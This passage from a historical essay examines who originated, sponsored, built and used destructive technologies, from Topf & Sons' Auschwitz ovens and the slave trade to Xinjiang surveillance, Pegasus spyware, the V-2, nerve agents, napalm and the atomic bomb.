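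Larger orders came in autumn 1941, when the SS was planning a new camp at Birkenau, next to Auschwitz. In an order dated 22 October 1941, published in translation by PHDN, the SS requested five ovens with three chambers each. The order refers to an earlier conversation between Prüfer and Karl Bischoff, the head of SS construction at Auschwitz, but does not show which of them suggested what.

The SS then turned Birkenau into an extermination camp. *Accessories and Accomplices within the Company*, published by the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance museum, documents that Topf also supplied ventilation for the gas chambers and that its engineers knew what the ventilation was for while they were planning it. Prüfer said he had known about the gassings since spring 1942, and he visited Birkenau at least a dozen times. The fitter Heinrich Messing worked thirty-five hours of overtime in one week of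 March 1943 installing the ventilation. In his report, he wrote "undressing room" instead of the SS's cover name, "morgue".

The engineers also went beyond their orders. Prüfer proposed heating a gas chamber with waste heat from the ovens, and the SS did so immediately, but later had to dismantle the equipment because it overheated. In September 1942 his colleague Fritz Sander wrote to the Topf brothers, who owned the company, about a four-storey oven that would burn bodies continuously, which was never built. In the letter, printed in Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance's *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS*, Sander wrote that such an oven must count "purely as a facility for extermination". He assumed that the SS was also approaching other manufacturers, and he wanted a patent so that Topf would have priority. The US museum attributes the patent application to Prüfer, but the letter is good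 evidence that the design was Sander's.

Money explains little of Topf's work for the SS. The SS accounted for less than 2 percent of the firm's turnover, according to a leaflet from the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance. The US museum's figure of 40 percent is the SS's share of the firm's oven sales. If both figures cover the same years, ovens of every kind brought in less than about 5 percent of turnover, and the SS was a minor customer for the company but a very important one for Prüfer's department.

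Prüfer himself had a little to gain. He earned commission, and he resented that his salary had fallen from 630 Reichsmarks a month before the Depression to 360. In February 1941 he resigned. *Pädagogische Begleitmaterialien zur internationalen Wanderausstellung* explains that under wartime labour rules an employee could leave only with the employer's consent. Because Prüfer designed all the ovens for the camps, the brothers could have ended their dealings with the SS by letting him go, but they gave him a raise to stay.

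Fear and fanaticism also explain little. According to the Erfurt museum, nobody forced the company to take the work, and it could have stopped without serious consequences. The brothers joined the Nazi party in 1933 after Nazi directors in the firm accused them of being too friendly with Jews, and they later protected employees with a Jewish parent from the Gestapo. Ludwig Topf did use the SS's help to avoid military service in 1941. But the museum thinks the company's involvement needed no more than a state that wanted the killing, a few individuals who gained from it, and engineers whose ambition was stirred by the technical problems.

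van Baar and Huisman (2012), in *The Ovenbuilders of the Holocaust*, find that several ordinary explanations of corporate crime apply to Topf, including rivalry between parts of a company and the gradual normalisation of wrongdoing. They also list the urge to survive, which seems less convincing here. The company had been in trouble during the Depression, but contracts to build granaries for the army had already rescued it.

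If Topf had refused the contracts, the delay might have saved lives at Auschwitz, but it would not have stopped the genocide. The SS had few suppliers to choose from and relied on civilian firms for expertise in cremation and ventilation. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes the disposal of bodies as the main obstacle slowing the killing at Auschwitz, so a refusal could have caused delay. But the SS had at least one other supplier, since the historian Annegret Schüle told DW that Topf was competing for the contracts with Heinrich Kori, a Berlin company. The SS also had another way to dispose of bodies, and burned them in ditches when the ovens could not keep up in the summer of 1944.

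### Working towards the Führer

Sander's oven counts as technology push because the SS had not requested it. But unlike Whitehead, Sander did not have to look for a customer, because he knew what the SS was doing and expected it to do more.

The British historian Ian Kershaw gave the best-known account of this kind of initiative. He took the phrase "working towards the Führer" from Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry. According to the London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox*, Willikens told a meeting of agricultural officials in February 1934 that Hitler found it hard to order from above everything he intended to achieve. He said it was their duty to work out what Hitler would want and start doing it themselves.

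Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, contrasts Hitler with Stalin, who chaired the important committees and sent out a stream of directives. Hitler disliked reading documents, sometimes did not appear until the afternoon, and gave vague instructions by word of mouth, yet his government became steadily more radical. Kershaw explains this by three functions Hitler served. He was a unifier, because competing groups could all claim to serve the same vague vision. He was an activator, because that vision encouraged officials, doctors and businessmen to pursue their own ambitions in his name. He was an enabler, because people who acted brutally in pursuit of his aims could usually count on approval from above.

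In annexed Poland, Hitler asked only that his regional leaders be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, began competing to reach that goal first. In May 1942 Greiser recommended killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and wanted Hitler consulted. Greiser replied that there was no need to ask again, because Hitler had already given him a free hand with the Jews.

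Greiser made the proposal without being sent an order, but he made it to a regime that was already murdering people on a vast scale, and he justified it with something Hitler had told him. So Hitler played a part even without a written order, and Greiser cannot be excused as merely obeying.

A ruler can also put into practice ideas that are older than his rule. Some German doctors had supported sterilisation for years, and weeks before Hitler took power, the German doctors' association proposed a law to allow it voluntarily. In July 1933 the new government made sterilisation compulsory.

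Historians can apply Kershaw's concept too widely, because almost any initiative under a dictator can be described as an attempt to please him. The concept is more persuasive when evidence shows that the subordinate knew what the ruler wanted and had reason to expect a reward. Both conditions hold for Greiser, but less strongly for Sander, who knew what the SS was doing but wrote to his employers about patents and rival firms. He was trying to win a customer as much as to please a leader. Subordinates also did not always have to anticipate what the regime wanted, since the army formally commissioned its rockets.

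### The Atlantic slave trade

The eventual user in these cases was a state, but in the Atlantic slave trade most of the demand came from private buyers. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, and nearly two million died on the crossing. Planters wanted labour, above all for sugar. Merchants and investors paid for the voyages, hoping to profit, and African rulers and merchants sold the traders most of the captives.

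The Portuguese and Spanish crowns licensed the slave trade from early on and took a share of the proceeds. But the English case suggests that governments were not the main source of demand. In 1672 Charles II chartered the Royal African Company and gave it a monopoly on English trade with West Africa, with his brother, the Duke of York, as its governor. Independent merchants evaded the monopoly and lobbied against it. In 1698 Parliament opened the trade to them in return for a 10 percent duty to maintain the company's forts on the African coast, and they were soon carrying far more enslaved people than the company. The trade did not shrink when the king's company was weakened, as it should have if royal sponsorship had been driving it.

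The state still made the slave trade safer and more profitable. The Royal Navy protected British merchant ships. In 1713 Spain gave Britain a contract to supply Spanish colonies in the Americas with 4,800 slaves a year. Britain passed the contract to the South Sea Company, whose shareholders included politicians and members of the royal family. British law treated the captives as property.

Shopkeepers sold restraints to slave-ship captains, who needed to control several hundred captives with a small crew. No government had specified the equipment. In 1787 the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson saw handcuffs, leg shackles and thumbscrews on open sale in a Liverpool shop and bought some as evidence.

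The historical claim therefore holds here only if "those in power" includes buyers and investors, though not necessarily everyone with money. A planter had legal power over the people he bought, even if he held no public office, and planters as a group had considerable influence over governments. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation for the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

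Parliament's 1807 ban on the British slave trade suggests that a state could only partly control a market it had not created. British merchants largely left the trade, although it was still profitable at the time. But buyers in Cuba and Brazil were still willing to pay, and other traders supplied them illegally for decades.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a computer system that police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, use to monitor the population, especially Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. It collects information from cameras, checkpoints and officials' home visits, and flags people the authorities consider suspicious. Local authorities began publishing procurement notices for it in 2016, during a campaign against what the government called violent terrorism.

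Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, it reverse engineered the app with Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to find out what officials were told to do. The app prompted officials to record details from a person's blood type to the colour of their car. It also instructed them to investigate people for using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or having certain foreign messaging apps. Some of the rules were very simple, such as checking anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else.

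The company that developed the app belonged at the time to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a large state-owned military contractor, so the Chinese state sponsored, built and used the app. The company's engineers may still have proposed features that nobody had requested, as Prüfer and Sander did, but the app doesn't show who suggested them. It also doesn't fully show how the central system chose whom to flag, because that software ran on police servers.

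The authorities' use of the results is better documented. The *China Cables*, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, record that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps for what they called education and training. The technology was not especially advanced, and its effect depended on a government willing to question and detain people on this scale.

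### Pegasus and NSO Group

Pegasus is spyware that gives its operator access to a phone's messages, calls, camera and microphone, sometimes without the target touching anything. NSO Group, a private Israeli company founded in 2010, developed it for sale to governments, and Israel's defence ministry has to approve the exports. NSO's founders previously ran a company that let phone companies repair customers' phones remotely, with the customer's permission. *The Battle for the World's Most Powerful Cyberweapon* (Bergman and Mazzetti, 2022) reports the founders' account that a European intelligence service then asked whether they could access phones without permission. If so, a government made the first request, but the story also suits a company that wants to present itself as serving the police.

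Jacobs points out in *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market* that the firm's customers include governments that could not have built a tool like Pegasus themselves. Xinjiang's authorities needed a large state contractor to build their system, whereas a government that buys Pegasus needs only the money and an Israeli export licence.

NSO says it sells only to vetted governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime. Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* notes that independent investigations have repeatedly found governments using Pegasus against journalists, dissidents and human rights workers. NSO also denies having any part in its customers' operations, which would mean it builds the spyware but never uses it. Starks (2026) reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*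 that Polish prosecutors charged nine people in December 2026 over the use of Pegasus, and that Tusk alleged NSO had had access to the data. His allegation is not proof, but if it is true, NSO was more than a supplier.

American courts have so far done little to make the spyware maker NSO pay. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users, and in May 2025 a jury awarded it about $167 million. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp but found the punitive damages excessive and cut the total to about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO appealed against the order. In June 2026, Meta accused NSO of breaking it and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt (Meta, 2026, *Fighting Spyware*).

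In October, Judge Hamilton refused to hold the spyware maker in contempt, finding that WhatsApp had not provided enough evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detected the activity because it feared helping spyware companies avoid detection. A victim may reasonably decide that winning a case isn't worth revealing its defences.

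Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, had less success suing NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. Pegasus operators had attacked their phones at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, more often in the days before a major story. The journalists wanted NSO to name the client behind the attacks. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed the lawsuit on 30 September 2026 because they had not persuaded the court that the case belonged in California. Their lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute intend to appeal, according to its statement, *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

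In 2025, a group of investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought control of NSO for an undisclosed price. David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel and once Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, became executive chairman. Whoever made the first request, the company is now trying to create demand. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* that Friedman has promised to recruit American law enforcement agencies as customers, and that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024.

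NSO has not yet succeeded with the American government. Since 2021 the United States has barred American firms from supplying NSO with certain technology, and NSO's attempts to reverse this had failed as of June 2026. A 2023 executive order prohibits federal agencies from buying spyware that threatens national security or enables human rights abuses. The order does not cover state and local police, which may be one reason Friedman is interested in them.

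## Rockets, nerve agents, napalm and the atomic bomb, 1932–1945

States paid for the German V-2 rocket, the first nerve agents, napalm and the atomic bomb, but only napalm began with something like an ordinary government order. Hobbyists were building liquid-fuelled rockets before the German army had a working one. A chemist looking for insecticides discovered the nerve agents by accident. Physicists, several of them refugees from Hitler, thought of the atomic bomb and then had to persuade governments to pursue it.

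| Weapon | Originator | Sponsor | Builder | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 rocket | Spaceflight enthusiasts for the liquid-fuelled rocket; artillery officers for the missile | German army | The army's research centre at Peenemünde, then a factory using camp prisoners | Hitler's government |
| Nerve agents | Gerhard Schrader, an industrial chemist | German state | The chemical company IG Farben | Nobody, because Hitler never ordered an attack |
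| Napalm | Louis Fieser's group at Harvard | US government | Fieser's group, then chemical firms | US armed forces |
| Atomic bomb | Physicists in several countries | US government, after a British report | The Manhattan Project | President Truman and his officials |

### The rocket society and the army

Germany's Society for Space Travel, founded in 1927, had no military purpose. Its members took their ideas from Hermann Oberth, who had published a book on space rockets in 1923. From 1930 they tested their own rockets on a disused ammunition dump outside Berlin. According to dynomight, they paid for these with membership dues and a few donations, and their best design climbed more than a kilometre.

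The army had meanwhile become interested in rockets, partly because the enthusiasts attracted so much publicity. Winter (1983) recounts that in 1929 Colonel Karl Becker, of the army's weapons office, ordered a survey of the literature, and that in December 1930 the office approved the equivalent of $50,000 a year for rockets. Becker told Captain Walter Dornberger to develop a liquid-fuelled rocket that would carry more than any artillery shell and fly further than any gun could shoot. The army had asked for such a weapon before it hired the people who built it. At the time, industry showed little interest, and the inventors whom the army secretly supported made no progress.

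In dynomight's version of what followed, the society demonstrated a rocket to the army in 1932, the launch failed, the army offered a contract anyway, and the members rejected it after a tumultuous debate. In Winter's less flattering account, Rudolf Nebel, the society's secretary, approached the army without telling the board and stood to receive 1,360 marks if the rocket worked. *Endlich verortet*, a German study of the army's test site at Kummersdorf, dates the launch to 22 June 1932. The rocket rose about 100 feet, turned sideways and crashed in a forest. Becker would support further work only in secret and on army premises, and Nebel refused. Nebel had sought an army contract, so he probably objected to the conditions rather than to making weapons.

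Nebel then found another sponsor, the city of Magdeburg, which wanted a rocket with a man inside it. His team managed only an unmanned one, which took off almost horizontally and landed on its belly 1,000 feet away. The city paid him 3,200 marks.

A successor society's refusal looks more principled. In October 1934 the founder of the British Interplanetary Society wrote to an American colleague that the German government had offered the successor society a lot of money if the results stayed secret and became government property. According to the letter, the society declined because it knew the government wanted a weapon. This evidence is second-hand, because the founder heard the story from a member he had met in London.

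Neither refusal hurt the army much, because it needed a few talented people rather than a society. Dornberger had noticed Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old student, while dealing with Nebel. Late in 1932 the army gave von Braun a research grant, a place to work at Kummersdorf and the chance to earn a doctorate in physics. A mechanic from the society followed him, and at least four more members joined after the army opened its research centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937. Von Braun later said that the army's money seemed "the only practical approach to space travel".

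The Nazi government also banned private rocket work, so that rocket builders in Germany could work only for the state. A court sent the manufacturer Friedrich Sander to prison for selling life-saving rockets to Italy. In Hanover the Gestapo warned a young experimenter, Albert Püllenberg, about the ban. He kept experimenting until 1937, took the engineering degree that Dornberger had recommended, and joined Peenemünde in 1939. Enthusiasts who did not want to work for the state could emigrate, as the writer Willy Ley did, or give up rockets.

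The V-2 drew much of its talent from people who dreamed of spaceflight, but firing a ton of explosive at a distant city was an artillery officer's idea. In January 1936 Becker told Dornberger to prove that his rocket had military value if he wanted more money. Two months later Dornberger set its requirements: it should carry a hundred times the explosive of the gun that had shelled Paris in 1918, travel twice as far, and still fit through a railway tunnel. Lienhard is therefore only half right to conclude that the V-2s "weren't the fruit of military vision at all" but came from Oberth's science and von Braun's dream of flying to the moon.

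This resembles what McNeill called command technology, except that the officer in charge of the builders wrote the command himself to keep his funding. In *The German V-2*, Dornberger (1963) insists that his group never received a specific written requirement from its superiors between 1932 and 1945.

Dornberger thought private inventors had failed because none had a rich sponsor, and that they had no idea how much money they would need. As late as 1941, Oberth offered to develop a rocket with a range of 200 miles for $10,000. The army spent 300 million marks on Peenemünde, which employed about 17,000 people at its peak.

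To win support, Becker and Dornberger argued that Germany must not fall behind other powers in a missile race. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, finds that they based this on sketchy information. No other country had a comparable programme, and Robert Goddard, the leading American rocket builder, was working with very little money.

Neufeld also corrects Dornberger's claim that Hitler had nothing to do with the rocket before 1943. Hitler cut the project's steel supply in November 1939. At a meeting in August 1941, which Dornberger left out of his memoirs, Hitler said the missile would revolutionise warfare throughout the world. He kept changing his mind about it. The army's leaders had started the programme and protected it largely without him, so for years "those in power" were a small number of artillery officers.

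Germany began firing V-2s in September 1944, mostly at London and Antwerp. In *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (National WWII Museum, 2019), Neufeld estimates that the missile killed about 5,000 people, and calls it an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb. He attributes at least 10,000 deaths among concentration camp prisoners to the programme, more than the missile itself caused. The programme's leaders shared responsibility for these deaths because they had decided, with Albert Speer's armaments ministry, to use prisoners in production.

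Dornberger contradicts himself about whether anyone could have replaced these builders. He writes that Peenemünde had at least a dozen experts, and that modern rocketry would have been delayed by decades if any one of them had been missing. A page later he writes that any skilled group working under the same conditions would have reached the same solutions. The army could do without Nebel and his society, but von Braun had no obvious equal in Germany in 1932. If he had refused too, the army might have lost a good deal of time.

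### Schrader and the duty to report

In December 1936, Gerhard Schrader was developing insecticides at IG Farben, Germany's dominant chemical company, when he accidentally exposed himself to a drop of a new compound. His pupils narrowed and he had trouble breathing. He did not offer his discovery to anybody, but an official ordinance of 1935 required the company to report the event to the war office, according to the medical review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*. The compound became tabun, the first nerve agent of its family, and Schrader's team later discovered sarin and others.

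The ordinance worked as a standing request for anything useful to the military that an industrial chemist happened to find. No official had asked for a nerve agent and no inventor had tried to sell one, so this is neither demand pull nor technology push in the usual sense. A government with such a rule can obtain inventions without knowing in advance what it wants or getting the inventor's agreement.

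The high command also took control of what IG Farben could publish. Records in Mazal Library's collection of the Nuremberg trials show that the high command repeatedly demanded secrecy for the company's patents, including those it developed on its own initiative, and offered compensation for any losses. According to the judgment in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, IG Farben was responsible for more than 75 percent of Germany's planned poison gas capacity in September 1939 and an estimated 90 percent by December 1942.

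Schrader hoped that his insecticides would help fight hunger, according to the Collaborative for Health and Environment. After the war he declined a British offer to develop chemical weapons and worked for Bayer. By then the Allies had captured Germany's stocks, so his refusal could not keep nerve agents from them. Someone else might have found such compounds fairly soon anyway, since a British chemist, Bernard Saunders, had described a related poison by 1941.

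Germany produced large amounts of tabun but never used it in battle. In May 1943 Hitler discussed poison gas with a group that included Speer and Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist. Ambros testified at his trial that the army proposed to expand tabun production but withdrew the plan a few months later. The tribunal gave him some credit for helping to dissuade Hitler from using gas. As a defendant, he had good reason to present himself this way, but his advice is still interesting because the Allies did not know about tabun.

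HistoryNet reports one interpretation in which Ambros deliberately misled Hitler. Ambros told Hitler that the company had patented the agent before the war. This was true and implied that the Allies knew about it, but Ambros must have known that the patent was secret. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* lists other possible reasons for Hitler's restraint, including fear of Allied retaliation, his own gassing in 1918 and the army's dependence on horses, which could not wear gas masks. Fear of retaliation seems the most plausible, and it would have made Ambros's advice more effective. If so, a builder influenced the decision by controlling what the user knew, although Hitler still made the decision.

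### Fieser's napalm

The American government had put Louis Fieser, an organic chemist at Harvard, to work on weapons before he thought of napalm, through a new research organisation under the engineer Vannevar Bush. This became the Office of Scientific Research and Development in 1941. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968) describes the office as independent of military control. It reported directly to President Roosevelt, who did not interfere in its operations. The scientists who ran it with Bush used government money to fund other scientists' work through contracts with universities and firms.

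Fieser's group developed napalm, a thickened petrol that sticks to what it burns, under one of these contracts in early 1942. They tested it on a Harvard playing field that July. Other groups were developing rival fillings for fire bombs, and American forces also used one of those, so Fieser's refusal would probably have affected the choice of filling more than the course of the war.

American bombers dropped napalm on Tokyo in March 1945, in a raid that killed around 100,000 people. Two decades later, when protesters blamed Fieser for napalm's use in Vietnam, he replied that developing a weapon was different from using it, and that he had expected napalm to burn buildings, not people. This describes his role accurately but is a poor excuse, because in 1943 the army had tested fire bombs in Utah on replicas of German and Japanese workers' homes, complete with furniture.

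### Physicists in search of a sponsor

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, months after leaving Nazi Germany. (dynomight wrongly dates his flight to 1937.) In such a reaction, particles from one atomic nucleus set off the next, so the energy released can grow very quickly. Szilard saw that this could make a bomb and wanted to keep it out of the wrong hands, so he patented the idea and offered it to the British government to keep it secret. The War Office saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936 but did nothing else with it.

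Szilard did not yet know which element would work. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result. Both pairs published openly, and within weeks physicists in several countries realised that a bomb might be possible.

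Szilard, who had moved to New York, asked his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and in April 1939 published evidence that a chain reaction was likely. Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb first. That summer he and other refugee physicists drafted a letter to Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign, because the president would recognize Einstein's name.

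The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. It asked Roosevelt only to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help them find money. He received it in October and set up an advisory committee, which provided $6,000 for materials. The American programme was small and slow for the next two years, although the dynomight essay says that the letter led to the creation of the Manhattan Project.

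A calculation made in Britain changed this. Frisch was by then at the University of Birmingham with Rudolf Peierls, another refugee. As foreigners from enemy countries, they could not work on radar, which was secret, so they had time to think about uranium. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb made from a rare form of uranium would need about a kilogram of it. Their figure was too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. Many physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium and be too heavy to carry by air.

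Frisch and Peierls warned in a short memorandum that an atomic bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they saw no defence against a German bomb except the threat of replying with another, so they recommended starting work at once.

The British government formed a committee of scientists, known as MAUD, to check the idea. In July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible, that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943, and that a suitable plant would cost about £5 million. The chairman of the American committee locked his copy of the findings in a safe. Mark Oliphant, the physicist who had first passed on the Birmingham memorandum, flew to the United States that August, discovered this, and urged leading American scientists to act.

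On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British conclusions to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale plants the following year. He also restricted questions of policy to a small group of senior officials, including Bush, so the scientists lost most of their say over what the government would do with the bomb.

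This is a stronger example of technology push than Whitehead's torpedo, because the physicists had no product to show and no hope of profit. They had to convince the government that it needed something it had not known was possible, and they did so mainly by describing what another government might do. Szilard, Frisch and Peierls probably would not have tried, and Roosevelt probably would not have listened, if a German bomb had not seemed plausible.

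### What only a state could supply

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, more than 300,000 times the committee's first $6,000. At its peak in 1944 it employed around 125,000 people. More than 80 percent of the money went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the bomb's nuclear material. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the weapon, received about 4 percent.

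No university could have paid for the atomic bomb, and no company had a reason to. DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering in the First World War, built and ran the plutonium plant in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It took the work because the government asked. The government could also give the project priority for materials, move people off the land it wanted and hide the spending from most of Congress.

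Britain had people to originate and build the bomb and a government willing to back them, but it could not spare the labour and materials for the plants it needed while fighting Germany. It had the crucial calculation and a favourable report, and Winston Churchill approved the work in 1941. In 1943 it agreed to send its scientists to join the American project, and it did not test a bomb of its own until 1952.

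### Germany's decision in 1942

Germany is the usual comparison, because it had good physicists, access to uranium and a state that spent heavily on new weapons. Its project also began with scientists. After the Paris group published its results in April 1939, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the war ministry that nuclear physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any existing one, and that the first country to use it would have an unbeatable advantage. The army took control of uranium research when the war began and put Erich Schumann in charge. He had watched Nebel's rocket crash at Kummersdorf seven years earlier.

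Early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and handed most of the research back to civilian institutes. In June Speer met Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, to ask what it needed. By Speer's account, the physicists asked for so little that he was rather annoyed, and they told him not to expect a weapon for several years. Speer continued to fund work on a reactor to generate energy. The project is usually said to have cost about 8 million marks in total, less than 3 percent of what the army spent on Peenemünde.

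The German state was able to fund a large, speculative weapon, since it was funding the V-2. But the United States and Germany differed in many ways besides which weapons their governments chose to fund, so those choices may not explain why the United States had an atomic bomb in 1945 and Germany did not.

German and Allied physics were only roughly comparable. From 1933 the Nazis drove out Jewish scientists, several of whom, including Frisch and Peierls, helped the Allies. German scientists also wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for controlling a reactor, according to a history of American secrecy quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). They turned to heavy water, which was rare, and never had enough of it. American physicists had the correct result by 1940 but, at Szilard's urging, did not publish it.

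That would make the secrecy campaign more successful than it first appeared, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an earlier study by Katja Grace that found Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best. Secrecy could also backfire. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that their countries must be building a bomb.

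The graphite error only partly explains why Germany did not build an atomic bomb. At least one German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities had probably spoiled the measurement, but the army still preferred heavy water to paying for purer graphite. A sponsor determined to have a bomb would have rechecked the result and pursued several methods at once, as the Americans did.

Some of the German physicists later suggested that they had not wanted to give Hitler a bomb. In August 1945, the British secretly recorded ten German scientists, including Heisenberg and Hahn, in a country house. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, and his early estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed were far too high. This suggests that he had never seriously worked the problem out. He may have been reluctant to, but it seems more likely that he thought a bomb was a long way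 off.

The German officials were right that a bomb would take too long, and this is the biggest problem for the comparison. The United States, with far more money and no bombers overhead, did not test a weapon until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Had Germany started a full programme in 1942 and matched the American pace, it would still have been too late. The army also made its decision on the advice of its physicists, who gave it little reason to approve a bomb and had not pressed for one as Dornberger and von Braun pressed for the rocket.

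Comparing the American project before and after 1941 is a better test of the sponsor's role. Many of the same physicists worked on it in both periods, and they achieved far more once the government had committed itself. The comparison is imperfect because they had also learned a lot in the meantime, and much of what they learned gave the government reason to fund the work. It supports the conclusion that building an atomic bomb in the 1940s required a determined state, but it does not show that one would have been enough in Germany.

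### Who decided to use the bomb

Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed the reason many of the scientists had given for building the bomb. Szilard tried to see the new president, Harry Truman, but the White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was unimpressed. On 1 June a committee of officials and scientific administrators recommended dropping the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant in Japan surrounded by workers' houses.

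Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed a report objecting to this. Their chairman was James Franck, a physicist who had served in Haber's gas unit in the previous war. The Franck report predicted that other countries would have the bomb within a few years, because the basic science was no secret. It warned that if the United States made a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose public support around the world and "precipitate the race of armaments". The report proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island first.

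The government consulted four other scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. They replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly. They also wrote that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions. The four scientists the officials had appointed agreed with them, so the officials could choose between groups of scientists instead of overruling all of them.

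Szilard then tried to reach President Truman directly. He began circulating a petition in early July, and 70 Chicago scientists signed the final version, dated 17 July. The petition was more cautious than the Franck report. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding.

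dynomight writes that the administration did not adopt this recommendation, which is true but makes the process sound more deliberate than it was. Szilard sent the petition through official channels so that nobody could accuse him of breaching security. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, held it until 1 August and then forwarded it to the office of the secretary of war, which filed it. Truman was in Europe and almost certainly never saw it. The order to bomb Japan had gone out on 25 July.

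The petition did not represent the views of all the scientists either. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them that month, 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Another 46 percent preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. That wording was vague enough to include an attack on a city, and the laboratory's director read it as support for one.

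Groves later described Truman's role as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. The order of 25 July told the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, and Nagasaki followed Hiroshima without a new instruction from the president. By then the use of the bomb, nearly as much as its production, would continue unless someone at the top stopped it. On 10 August Truman stopped any more atomic attacks without his express permission.

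A few scientists refused to take part, including Meitner, who turned down an invitation to join the project in 1943. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. In a 1985 account, he wrote that he asked to leave after learning late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its attempt. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve that year.

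By then the project had thousands of scientists and engineers, and there is no sign that his leaving delayed the first test, which took place less than seven months later. One person's refusal could have mattered more in 1940, when very few people knew the argument that persuaded the British government. If Frisch and Peierls had kept quiet, somebody else would probably have made the same calculation, but a delay of even a few months might have meant that the war ended before the bomb was ready. Refusing was therefore most likely to matter early on, when fear of Germany gave the physicists their strongest reason to help.

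Rotblat thought his colleagues stayed because they were curious about the science, expected the bomb to save American lives, or feared for their careers. Oppenheimer later said they had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered. A collective refusal at that point might have slowed the work, but Rotblat could not try to start one. Security officers had accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They believed he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

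## Who pressed for new weapons in the Cold War

In 1939 physicists had to approach a president through Einstein to get $6,000 for nuclear research. Ten years later the American government ran permanent laboratories where scientists were paid to think of new weapons. Solly Zuckerman in Britain and Herbert York in the United States, both former government advisers on defence science, concluded that such scientists drove the nuclear arms race and that officials supplied the reasons afterwards. If they were right, the most destructive weapons ever made were not built because governments requested them, even though governments paid for all of them.

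### Zuckerman and York on the laboratories

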